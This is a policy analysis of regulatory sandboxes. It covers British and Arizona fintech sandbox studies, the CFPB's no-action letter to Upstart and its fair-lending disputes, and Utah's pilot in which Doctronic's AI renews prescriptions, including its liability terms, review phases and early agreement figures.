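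Cornelli and colleagues argue that the sandbox helped investors learn more about the firms and reduced what the firms spent on working out the rules. Entry had more effect where investors knew least, which supports the first claim. The increase was concentrated among firms less than four years old, and it was larger for venture capital deals than for others. It was also larger among foreign investors and those who had never backed the firm before.

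For the second, the researchers looked at firms whose chief executives had a legal background and so presumably needed less help from an FCA case officer. These firms gained about half as much as the others.

The timing also fits certification. The increase appeared in the first quarter after entry, peaked in the third and disappeared after about two years. If investors had been discovering good firms over time, funding would have risen more gradually. But a firm also needs more cash when it is preparing to launch, whatever investors think of the FCA, and the researchers accept that this could explain part of the increase.

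The researchers' main caveat is that firms don't enter the sandbox at random. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected applicants, so outsiders can't compare firms that barely got in with firms that barely missed, which would be a much stronger test. Some rejected firms may be in the matched group. The researchers also say too little time had passed to assess the effect on consumers or financial stability. That gap matters a great deal when judging sandboxes as a way to test risky services, because a lender that harms its customers can still attract investors and stay in business.

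### A second study of the same cohorts

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) covers the same five cohorts but reports less benefit to firms from participating. It separates two effects. "Screening" is the difference between sandbox firms and similar firms outside, which arises if better firms apply or the FCA picks them. "Momentum" is the change in a sandbox firm after it enters.

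Each sandbox firm was paired with one start-up in the same industry and founded in the same year. The samples were small, with 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising. The comparison firms came from Beauhurst, a database of high-growth companies. Many companies are listed there because they have already attracted investment, so the sandbox firms were held to a fairly high standard.

The sandbox firms still did better on several measures. They averaged 22 employees, against 11 for the comparison firms, and raised money in 17% of quarters, against 13%, but they did not have significantly more assets. Hellmann and colleagues found no significant improvement after entry in any of these paired comparisons. In the raw figures, sandbox firms raised money slightly less often after entry, in 16% of quarters compared with 20% before.

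They also repeated the analysis using only sandbox firms, as Cornelli and colleagues had done. In this version, the estimates after entry were all positive. The number of employees rose by nearly half, though this was statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. The estimates for fundraising were too imprecise to show an effect.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the sandbox-only analysis, Hellmann and colleagues estimated that entry raised the chance of fundraising by about 2 percentage points a quarter, with a margin of error from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 9. The 3.1-point increase that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range, so the Hellmann study neither confirms nor refutes the Cornelli study.

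The results differ partly because the studies used different methods. Cornelli and colleagues compared each firm with its own past, which removes permanent differences between firms. Hellmann and colleagues adjusted for industry, age and location, which left more of the variation between firms in their estimates and made a modest effect harder to detect. In their fundraising sample, they also followed firms for up to three years after entry, and for more than ten quarters on average. If the benefit fades after two years, averaging over three will make it look smaller.

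Hellmann and colleagues point to another difference, which is that the regressions by Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, whether it is in London and whether its chief executive is a man. Unless the researchers first centred these variables on their averages, the headline figure describes a firm that scores zero on each, which here would be a brand-new firm outside London run by a woman. Since younger firms gained more, that figure could overstate the benefit to a typical participant.

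The claim that the FCA admits stronger firms is better supported, since both the accounts and the fundraising data point that way. A temporary increase in funding after entry is plausible but less certain. The two may be connected, because if investors believe that the FCA selects well, they have good reason to treat admission as a sign that an unfamiliar firm is strong.

Certification can also mislead. An investor can ask for the firm's accounts and test plan, but a customer may see only that a regulator admitted the firm, and may conclude that the product is safe. A firm could also cite its place in one sandbox when asking regulators elsewhere to relax their rules.

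### Effects on other firms

Hellmann and colleagues found their most favourable evidence among companies outside the sandbox. After each additional firm entered, the number of new high-growth companies in its industry was roughly 9% higher two quarters later, and the number of existing ones raising capital was about 4% higher after a year. No similar pattern appeared in the year before a firm entered, which makes it less likely that the FCA was simply admitting firms from industries that were already growing quickly.

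Imitation is one possible cause. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in Britain, which let the public buy shares in start-ups, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves by completing short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a similar platform then knew that the FCA would probably accept this method. A sandbox could help a whole industry in this way, by showing what the regulator will allow, even if participants gained little.

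Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the industry is the "real beneficiary" of the scheme, but their evidence isn't strong enough to support that. They estimated effects on new companies across 23 industries and on fundraising across 18, for each of the four quarters after entry. Only three of the eight estimates were statistically significant, even by a loose standard. The FCA may also be good at spotting industries that are about to grow, in which case the growth would have happened without the sandbox.

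### Arizona and the small-market problem

Arizona's sandbox had admitted 13 companies by March 2022, three and a half years after it opened. Eleven had left and two were still active, according to the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Arizona’s fintech sandbox*. The count does not separate firms that obtained a licence from those that closed or lost interest, so it can't show how many tests succeeded. The network, which promotes start-ups, found no information on the programme's effect on growth or jobs and concluded that nobody could say whether the sandbox had met its aims.

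The $500 application fee is unlikely to have kept firms away. An applicant can qualify with either an emerging technology or a new use for an existing one. It must also submit plans for running the test, protecting consumers and leaving the sandbox.

Arizona admitted 13 firms, which is at least as many per person and per year as Britain. The FCA had accepted 172 firms by the end of 2023, according to its *10 Year Anniversary*, in a country with about nine times Arizona's population. But how much a regulator learns depends on the total number of tests it watches, and 13 firms spread across lending, payments and other services give Arizona's officials few chances to compare similar firms.

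The main limit on demand is probably what a state can offer. A successful British participant can apply for authorisation to serve the whole country. A successful firm in Arizona must obtain an ordinary state licence, which doesn't allow it to operate anywhere else. During the test it must also avoid triggering other states' laws, which is awkward for an online service. For a company planning a national launch, relief from one state's licensing rules may not be worth two years of reporting and a cap on customers. *Regulatory sandbox as a frontier for innovation and sustainability* (2025), a review of 40 articles, similarly concludes that sandboxes are effective in countries that already have a lot of fintech activity.

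Some firms do value the experience. Verdigris Holdings entered Arizona's sandbox in 2019 to develop cheap financial services for people without bank accounts, and later became the parent of a digital banking company, BrightFi. Its chief executive, Michael Coghlan, told the Arizona Attorney General's Office that the sandbox gave the company confidence and "a degree of latitude" to test its approach. The office published this as a success story, so it is evidence of what a sandbox can do for one willing participant, not of the usual result.

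Makers of autonomous medical AI could gain more from admission. Unlike a lender, the maker of an AI prescriber has no ordinary licence it can use instead, so a waiver from even a small state is worth much more to it.

### The FCA's AI testing schemes

In 2025 the FCA added two schemes for AI, and both admit firms differently from the original sandbox. One of them, the Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms data, computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia and AI software to develop a product. It resembles the "virtual sandbox" that the FCA had left to industry ten years earlier. The first round drew 132 applications and supported 23 firms. In July, Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox to expand AI testing* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic had agreed to provide access to its Claude models for the second round.

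The other scheme, AI Live Testing, is for products that are nearly ready for customers. The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) describes it as a way out of "POC paralysis", in which firms build a proof of concept and never deploy it. Advai, which specialises in checking AI systems, provides technical support. Many participants are established companies. Tuahene (2026), in *FCA to assess good and bad use of AI*, lists NatWest, Santander and Monzo in the first group and Barclays, UBS and Experian in the second.

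Banks of this size do not need a regulator's endorsement to raise money. When Cornelli and colleagues added firms with large or listed parents to their analysis, they found no increase in those firms' funding after entry. Large banks have other reasons to take part, such as learning how the FCA will apply its rules to AI before they offer a product to millions of customers. The funding studies are therefore a poor guide to what AI Live Testing achieves. A useful evaluation would have to examine how the systems performed and how customers fared.

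In October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws on both schemes for examples of good and poor practice. The second group of live tests was due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA promises in *FS25/5* (2025) to publish an evaluation of AI Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027.

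## Customer limits, disclosure and liability

Before a test begins, the regulator and the firm agree on how many people the firm may serve, what it must tell them and who pays if something goes wrong. Financial regulators have developed sensible terms for this, but they have published very little about how customers fared. Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserved patients' right to sue but left the company to write its own liability terms and choose its insurance. Four months after announcing the pilot, the state asked for changes.

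### Safeguards in finance

According to the FCA's 2017 lessons-learned report, firms that used digital currencies to transfer money had to guarantee the customer's funds and refund them in full if they went missing on the way. Firms testing automated advice had to use human checks like those the FCA had suggested in 2015. That year the FCA had also considered requiring every participant to repay all its customers' losses, including investment losses, and to prove beforehand that it could afford to. It kept to its case-by-case approach instead.

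Arizona put more of its limits into statute. *Scope*, the section of the Arizona Legislature's sandbox law that sets them, normally limits a product test to 10,000 consumers and caps a single consumer loan at $15,000. A firm can get wider access if it shows adequate capital, risk management and oversight. Weaker applicants may have to accept a smaller test. According to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a start-up willing to serve only several hundred people probably would not need extensive financial records or much cash. The office sets no minimum bond for money transmitters, but a substantial bond can make up for a lack of cash.

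Arizona Revised Statutes' *Consumer protection* (2026) requires participants to disclose their name, contact details and sandbox registration number to customers before providing the product. Arizona Revised Statutes' *Recordkeeping and reporting requirements* (2026) requires a participant whose product fails early to notify the state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the participant must be prepared to deal with any risk of harm to its customers.

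Under Arizona Revised Statutes' *Reporting requirements; monitoring; enforcement; agreements* (2018), the attorney general can remove a firm from the sandbox on reasonable suspicion that it is breaking the state's consumer fraud law, which still applies there. The firm has no administrative appeal. Removal is quick but does not compensate anyone. Fraud law mainly addresses deception, so it may not help a customer who bought an honestly described product that worked badly.

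These safeguards may have worked well, but the evidence for them is mostly that they look reasonable. Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to judge them, such as how many test customers lost money, how much they lost and how much they recovered. The studies of British participants measured funding and survival. Arizona's attorney general expected lenders to report interest rates, late payments and defaults, and planned to collect complaints, but there appears to be no public analysis of that information.

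### What a customer cap can and cannot do

A cap on the number of customers limits the total harm from a test, but it doesn't reduce the risk to each customer. If a service seriously harms one customer in 1,000, a test with 10,000 customers would seriously harm about ten people, and a test with 1,000 customers would seriously harm about one.

Customer caps are especially useful against faults that spread across a service, because they limit how many people can be harmed. A careless clinician or loan officer harms only their own patients or customers, but a bad software update can repeat one mistake for every user before anyone notices.

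A limit on transaction size does more to protect each customer. Arizona's $15,000 loan limit restricts how much one person can borrow through one product. With one loan each, 10,000 customers could borrow at most $150 million. Medicine has no real equivalent. A patient whose blood thinner is wrongly renewed is exposed for less time with a 30-day supply than with a 90-day supply, but a bleed in that time could still be fatal. A regulator can make harm less likely by excluding dangerous drugs or requiring a doctor's review, but it can't limit how severe the harm will be.

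The Doctronic agreement sets no maximum number of patients. It restricts the service to Utah residents, listed drugs and renewals of up to 90 days. Its thresholds of 250 and 1,000 patients determine how doctors review the AI's decisions, and the company can keep adding patients after it passes them. Utah could have set a maximum, since applicants are expected under its sandbox statute to limit the scale of their tests. A cap would be most valuable in the later stages, when doctors no longer check each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. But a small test is less likely to reveal rare harms.

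### The Upstart letter

The closest financial precedent for relaxing rules on AI is a no-action letter from 2017. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued it to Upstart, an online lender whose model used education and work history as well as ordinary credit data. The letter covered only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and its implementing regulation. The letter lasted three years and was renewable, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Issues First No-Action Letter To Marketplace Lender*.

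Mondaq's *CFPB Issues First No-Action Letter to Online Lender Using Alternative Data* reported that the CFPB insisted its letter to Upstart was not an interpretation of the law, a waiver or a safe harbor. In return for the letter, Upstart agreed to give the CFPB information about its applications, how it chose which loans to approve and how it would reduce risks to consumers.

The CFPB published results for Upstart's model in 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. The model approved 27% more applications than a traditional model and produced average annual interest rates that were 16% lower in relative terms (for example, 21% instead of 25%), according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB gives boost to use of alternative data and machine learning* (2019). According to Reg Report's *Bureau asserts use of ‘alternative data’ by one firm reaped benefits*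 (2019), applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to be approved, those earning less than $50,000 were 13% more likely, and those with credit scores from 620 to 660 were about twice as likely.

These figures are encouraging, but Upstart ran the simulations and analyses itself. The figures also measure access to loans and their price, so a borrower who can't repay still counts as a success on both measures.

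To test for discrimination, Upstart compared approvals and interest rates for minority, female and older applicants under its model with those under the traditional model. The CFPB reported "no disparities that require further fair lending analysis under the compliance plan". This comparison can show whether a group does worse under the new model than under the old, but it can miss a gap between groups. Suppose the old model approves 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and the new one approves 50% and 26%. Both groups benefit, but the gap widens from 20 percentage points to 24.

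For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested loan quotes from Upstart for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. The test used only a few invented profiles, so it could not show how common such differences were.

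Upstart then agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. In 2021 the firm reported that Black applicants were approved significantly less often than white applicants. A gap like this does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because differences in credit risk may justify it. But the lender may still have to use a less discriminatory model if one would predict repayment about as well. Relman Colfax looked for such a model, but its final report in 2024 recorded an impasse with Upstart over whether to adopt one.

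The monitor and the CFPB measured different things, so their findings don't contradict each other. But a reader of the 2019 results could easily have concluded that the racial disparities had gone away. Pressure from advocates led to the outside review, which the 2017 letter did not require.

The CFPB issued Upstart a second letter in November 2020 and ended it in June 2022 at the company's request. Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model without waiting for CFPB review. This problem is likely to recur for AI in sandboxes, because a regulator assesses one version of a product while the firm has good reasons to keep changing it. Doctronic's proposal also includes regular updates, and its agreement does not expressly require the state to approve each new version of the model.

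The CFPB let its policies on no-action letters and sandbox approvals expire on 30 September 2022. According to *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022), by the bankers' association ICBA, it had concluded that the policies were not transparent enough and did not advance innovation that benefited consumers. It revived them in January 2025, days before the change of administration. Under the revived policy, the CFPB (2025) accepts applications for products that address an unmet need and excludes minor adjustments and products designed to exploit gaps in the law. The law firm Husch Blackwell pointed out in *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) that new leadership could rescind the policies immediately. A firm that relies on such a letter therefore depends on the regulator's continued support as well as its own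 conduct.

### What Utah's waiver leaves in place

Utah's waiver protects Doctronic only from enforcement by the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. Injured patients, other members of the public and the rest of the state government keep every legal remedy they had. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the AI office and the licensing division that arise from the pilot.

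The division's promise extends to doctors. Each renewal carries the name of a human prescriber, and the division will not discipline that doctor for relying on the AI, as long as the doctor serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A patient could still sue the doctor. But the threat of losing a licence is one of the main reasons doctors are careful about what goes out under their name, and the waiver removes that threat for these renewals.

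Another exemption could make it harder to bring a claim. Utah normally requires telehealth providers to create medical records and make them available to patients, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from this duty. Doctronic promised to log every decision, and federal privacy law may give patients access to some of what the company keeps. Even so, this is a strange duty to waive, because a patient who wants to prove that the AI made a mistake needs a record of what it asked and why it approved the drug.

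Utah's statute allows sandbox agreements to include restitution to users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, but the Doctronic agreement has no such clause. Patients have to rely on ordinary liability law, and therefore on the terms that Doctronic asks them to accept.

### How Doctronic's liability terms changed

Those terms originally worked against the protections in the agreement. The AI office's *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 quoted a clause under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, so a patient would have needed more than 50 in six months to raise the cap above $200.

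The AI office reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause entirely and, for renewals under the pilot, removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and the damages cap. A week later, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen complained that AI health companies were trying to avoid the liability that clinicians face.

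Doctronic has since made most of these changes. *Healthcare AI*, the state's presentation to its medical licensing board, lists updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* no longer contain the malpractice clause, and they exclude Utah renewals from the chatbot's disclaimers and the $200 cap. The terms now state that the named prescriber has a doctor–patient relationship with the patient and that each renewal is the practice of medicine by that doctor, even if the doctor never reviews it.

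This helps patients, since a malpractice claim usually depends on a doctor–patient relationship. It may also help Doctronic meet the federal requirement for a licensed prescriber, although a doctor who never sees a request probably hasn't made the decision. The company could use the same wording to argue that the doctor, not the software's maker, is responsible for an error. A court would then have to decide how much care a doctor owes a patient whose case only a machine has examined.

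Several limits remain:

- Doctronic replaced the $200 cap with another one. Its total liability for renewal claims can't exceed the limits of its professional and technology insurance, and the terms do not give those limits.
- The general exclusion of "special" and "consequential" damages has no exception for renewals. Lawyers often use "special damages" for medical bills and lost wages, so this exclusion could matter a great deal if a tribunal enforced it.
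- Patients must take most disputes to individual arbitration. They give up a jury and class actions unless they opt out by post within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms.
- A patient who knowingly gives false or materially incomplete information may have to cover the company's resulting costs. The AI relies heavily on what patients report, so Doctronic could raise this in many disputes.

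The terms state that some liability can't legally be limited, and American courts have often refused to enforce advance waivers of medical negligence claims, so the old malpractice clause might have failed in court. It may mainly have discouraged patients from claiming, and the insurance cap could do the same on a smaller scale. Arbitration threatens learning more than compensation, because a private ruling on an AI error does little to inform other patients or set a precedent.

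The timing also matters because Doctronic could try to hold people who used the service before the rewrite to the terms they had accepted. The practical risk was probably small. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI office's status report from about three months after launch, states that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal and that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Although the state corrected the terms while doctors were still checking the AI's work, it could have read them before signing the agreement.

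### Who insures the AI

Utah's signed agreement with Doctronic contains no clause on insurance, although Sheppard Mullin described the pilot's malpractice cover as "contractual". The agreement requires only that Doctronic have the financial resources to deploy its technology responsibly. The cover comes from a policy that Doctronic says it carries for the AI (Fortune, 2026), and the agreement does not stop the company from reducing or dropping it.

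This gap became more important when Doctronic tied its liability to its insurance. Suppose the policy pays up to $1 million in total and one software fault injures five patients, each with losses of $500,000. If the cap applies to their combined claims of $2.5 million, they would recover an average of 40% of their losses. The wording does not make clear whether the cap applies this way. Utah could fix much of this by requiring and publishing a minimum amount of coverage per patient.

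Insurance also pays only when someone is legally liable. Mello, the Stanford professor who had earlier assessed the pilot, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts had not yet decided whether a company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. She also thought most of the drugs in the pilot were low risk. The revised terms make a claim easier to bring, but nobody yet knows how a court or arbitrator would judge the AI's conduct.

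### What patients are told

Before the AI handles a renewal request, the agreement requires Doctronic to tell patients its name and contact details, that they are dealing with generative AI, exactly how it will use and share their data, and how to complain to the state. The information must be clear and conspicuous, and patients must acknowledge it before they can continue. In its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, Doctronic also promised to tell patients about the programme, obtain their consent and let them ask for a doctor at any point.

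In practice, patients see an automated prompt and click "I agree". The agreement requires a conspicuous disclosure, but the prompt explains data use only through a link to the full terms of service. Few patients are likely to follow the link and read a long legal document to renew a $4 prescription. The terms also contain information that patients might want before they agree, such as that the named doctor may never look at their request.

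None of the four required disclosures covers the medical risks. Doctronic does not have to tell patients how often the AI and doctors disagree, what kinds of mistakes the AI makes or what it can't check. Doctronic's terms list risks for its video visits, including that the doctor may not have a complete medical record, but contain no similar list for AI renewals. The warning that the AI's output may be inaccurate is in the chatbot disclaimers, which no longer apply to renewals. That change gave patients stronger legal rights but also removed a useful warning. Doctronic could restore the warning without limiting its liability.

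The agreement deals more directly with the risk that patients will mistake admission to the sandbox for approval. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising or media without the state's written permission, and its terms of service say that Utah does not endorse the service. But the state's own press release announced a "groundbreaking partnership" with the company, and patients are more likely to have seen news coverage of the announcement than the disclaimer.

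## How Utah's AI prescribing pilots work

Doctronic's AI handles most of the prescription renewal process, but about seven months into the pilot a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. Utah's medical licensing board had already asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined, tightened some conditions, and in October 2026 announced three more pilots, including one in which an AI diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription.

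### One renewal from start to finish

Suppose a man in Utah has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for years and has run out of refills. He can start a request by scanning a QR code at the counter of a participating pharmacy, according to Doctronic's page for pharmacists. Doctronic's *Prescription refills*, written for patients, states that the software first checks that he is in Utah. The company's proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the remaining steps.

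The patient creates a free account and proves his identity through an outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me. The check has to meet IAL2, a federal standard for verifying identity remotely. Without this check, someone could open several accounts and collect several supplies of the same drug.

Next he photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the picture. If it can't identify him or the prescription, it ends the request and gives him an email address for technical support. Otherwise it queries Surescripts, a national network with records of filled prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the AI must hand the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Utah calls this handover an escalation.

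If the records match, the AI interviews him. It confirms what he takes, how often and for which condition, and asks whether the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in his health, and whether he has had the right laboratory tests. For lisinopril, these would usually measure kidney function and potassium. The AI relies on his answers and cannot take his blood pressure.

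The AI then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It is not allowed to change the dose or start a new drug. It must escalate if the case falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient's symptoms suggest a complication from the drug. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. A language model separately reviews every conversation for errors.

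In the pilot's first phase, a Utah doctor checks the recommended renewal before the system sends it to the pharmacy as an ordinary electronic prescription. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that an AI generated the renewal, and a pharmacist who has doubts about the renewal can refer it to one of the company's doctors. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. The proposal leaves that number to the accepted standard of care for each drug.

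### The drug list

The formulary, the list of drugs the AI may handle, had 192 entries when the parties signed the agreement. It ranges from vitamins, melatonin and ibuprofen to antidepressants, contraceptives, dementia drugs and blood thinners. Before launch, Doctronic removed several riskier drugs on the recommendation of doctors and pharmacists advising the state.

The list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The AI office's statement that it also excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring is only partly true. The list omits warfarin, lithium and methotrexate, which need frequent blood tests, but includes levothyroxine, metformin and spironolactone, for which doctors ordinarily check patients' thyroid, kidney or potassium levels.

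Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, described the first list as "very conservative" in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. He hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once the company has shown that the system is safe and effective.

### The three phases

The pilot is a staged release, a plan in which human review loosens step by step after set numbers of cases. The original agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set these phases:

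1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system's performance every year.

The second phase adds the risk that a patient will have taken the drug before a doctor finds a mistake. The state has told its medical board that doctors will review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, but the agreement sets no deadline. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check only 10% of cases in this phase, although the agreement requires a review of every case.

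The agreement names the measures for each phase but doesn't set a passing score for any of them. The first phase measures the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement also doesn't specify whether a higher approval rate is better, which matters because an AI could raise its approval rate by being less careful.

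The AI office has since changed the conditions for leaving the first phase. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now leaves that phase separately, after 250 prescriptions within the group and only with the office's approval. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, 250 successful renewals of mostly blood pressure pills could have ended advance review for blood thinners too.

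The new rule could also make the first phase much longer. The original formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular, mental health and eye drugs. If the state groups drugs by these same classes, moving the whole list to the second phase would take at least 2,250 prescriptions, and the less commonly prescribed classes could take far longer than the rest.

Doctronic's 12-month term began when the last party signed on 24 October 2025, but the programme went live only in December, according to Deseret News (2026). The AI office says any continuation beyond October 2026 would be a separate decision. The office does not appear to have announced publicly whether it extended the term.

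### The first five months

Utah published a data sheet in May 2026 covering the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both reported its percentages without the number of requests behind them, though Fierce Healthcare called the sample small. The percentages refer to different groups of cases, so they are easier to follow as shares of 100 typical requests:

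| What happened | Cases per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72 |
| First doctor agreed | about 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor approved | about 4 |
| Neither doctor approved | about 2 |
| AI escalated the case | 28 |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation | about 19 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | about 9 |

The first doctor agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases. When Doctronic's doctors disagreed with a recommended renewal, they typically wanted information the AI didn't have, such as a laboratory result.

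The state's figure of 97% agreement on recommended renewals counts a case as appropriate if either doctor approved it. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second doctor might have questioned some of the cases that the first approved. The 91% figure is a better guide to how often one doctor reading the AI's notes would renew the prescription.

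Another weakness of both figures is that the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention one, the doctor could easily agree with a bad decision. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The AI office has started an independent review.

Most of the disagreement about escalations came from the system's caution, which delays patients but keeps a doctor involved. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and added that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. Regulators should pay close attention to any such tuning, since preventing unnecessary escalations could also prevent necessary ones.

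In an earlier status report covering about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that Doctronic had rated the seriousness of the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and that none rated higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside security testers found potential weaknesses under adversarial use, but the office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

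The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits", because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support in several languages and more thorough medical histories. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts" and that some patients immediately renewed a second or third prescription. This suggests people find the service convenient, but not that they take their medicine more reliably or stay healthier.

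Doctronic's proposal also cited the company's study of how well its AI diagnoses patients. In 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study did not cover prescription renewals.

### Is a pharmacy record enough?

Critics objected that the AI would renew prescriptions without seeing the patient's health record. In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed this objection and asked Doctronic to change its liability terms.

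Surescripts can show when a pharmacy dispensed a drug. A full electronic health record may also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, diagnoses, drug reactions and notes from recent visits. For example, it might show that a patient on metformin has failing kidneys, or that a patient on an antidepressant has a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Hospital discharge notes might show that a doctor stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data.

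The office's main defence was that human prescribers often lack this information too. In primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never seen. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission.

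These comparisons are fair but incomplete, and the office acknowledged their limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient personally. There is little national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals. The office also conceded that a full record matters most for long-term conditions, which are what Doctronic treats.

It considered three options. Under the strictest, Doctronic could renew a drug only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment with one of its clinicians. Under the softer option, Doctronic had to recommend one of these steps on the patient's first or second visit, but the patient could decline and would be asked why. The third was to leave the pilot unchanged.

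The office recommended the softer requirement because it worried that a strict rule would exclude the people most likely to benefit. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But the strict option included a free appointment for patients with no retrievable record, which weakens this argument. It would have excluded only those who also declined the appointment. Asking patients why they decline would at least show what obstacles they face.

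A second argument was that the formulary already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. The office undercut this in the same memorandum by proposing extra checks, including laboratory tests, for drugs that were still on the list. Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had publicly raised concerns about several of these drugs. After consulting clinical experts, the office proposed the following:

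- **Flecainide.** Doctronic should remove this drug for irregular heartbeats, which can itself cause dangerous rhythms in some patients, along with other drugs of its type.
- **Blood thinners.** Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. Any positive answer should go to a doctor. The first supply should last 30 days, with a doctor's visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year after that. Current laboratory results should be on file before the AI releases a refill.
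- **Steroids.** The AI should never renew a short, tapering course by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a doctor at day 60 and then every quarter, to check for effects on blood sugar, bones and the adrenal glands.
- **Chlorthalidone.** Patients taking this diuretic should have a basic blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90.

These checks are sensible but leave gaps. The memorandum does not name ticagrelor, which also prevents clotting and was on the original list. Furosemide and hydrochlorothiazide, two other diuretics on the list, can disturb a patient's salts much as chlorthalidone does.

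The AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that Doctronic's formulary no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a potentially habit-forming sedative in some headache pills. The same answer lists changes to the contract but does not mention the new checks for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone.

The office also weighed the harm of patients not taking their medicine, which by one estimate is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Easier renewals could prevent only some of this harm. Pavelle attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, a figure that includes patients who can't afford their drugs.

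### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office on 20 April that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and recommended suspending the programme immediately. Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and shape policy, so the failure to consult it beforehand is harder to excuse.

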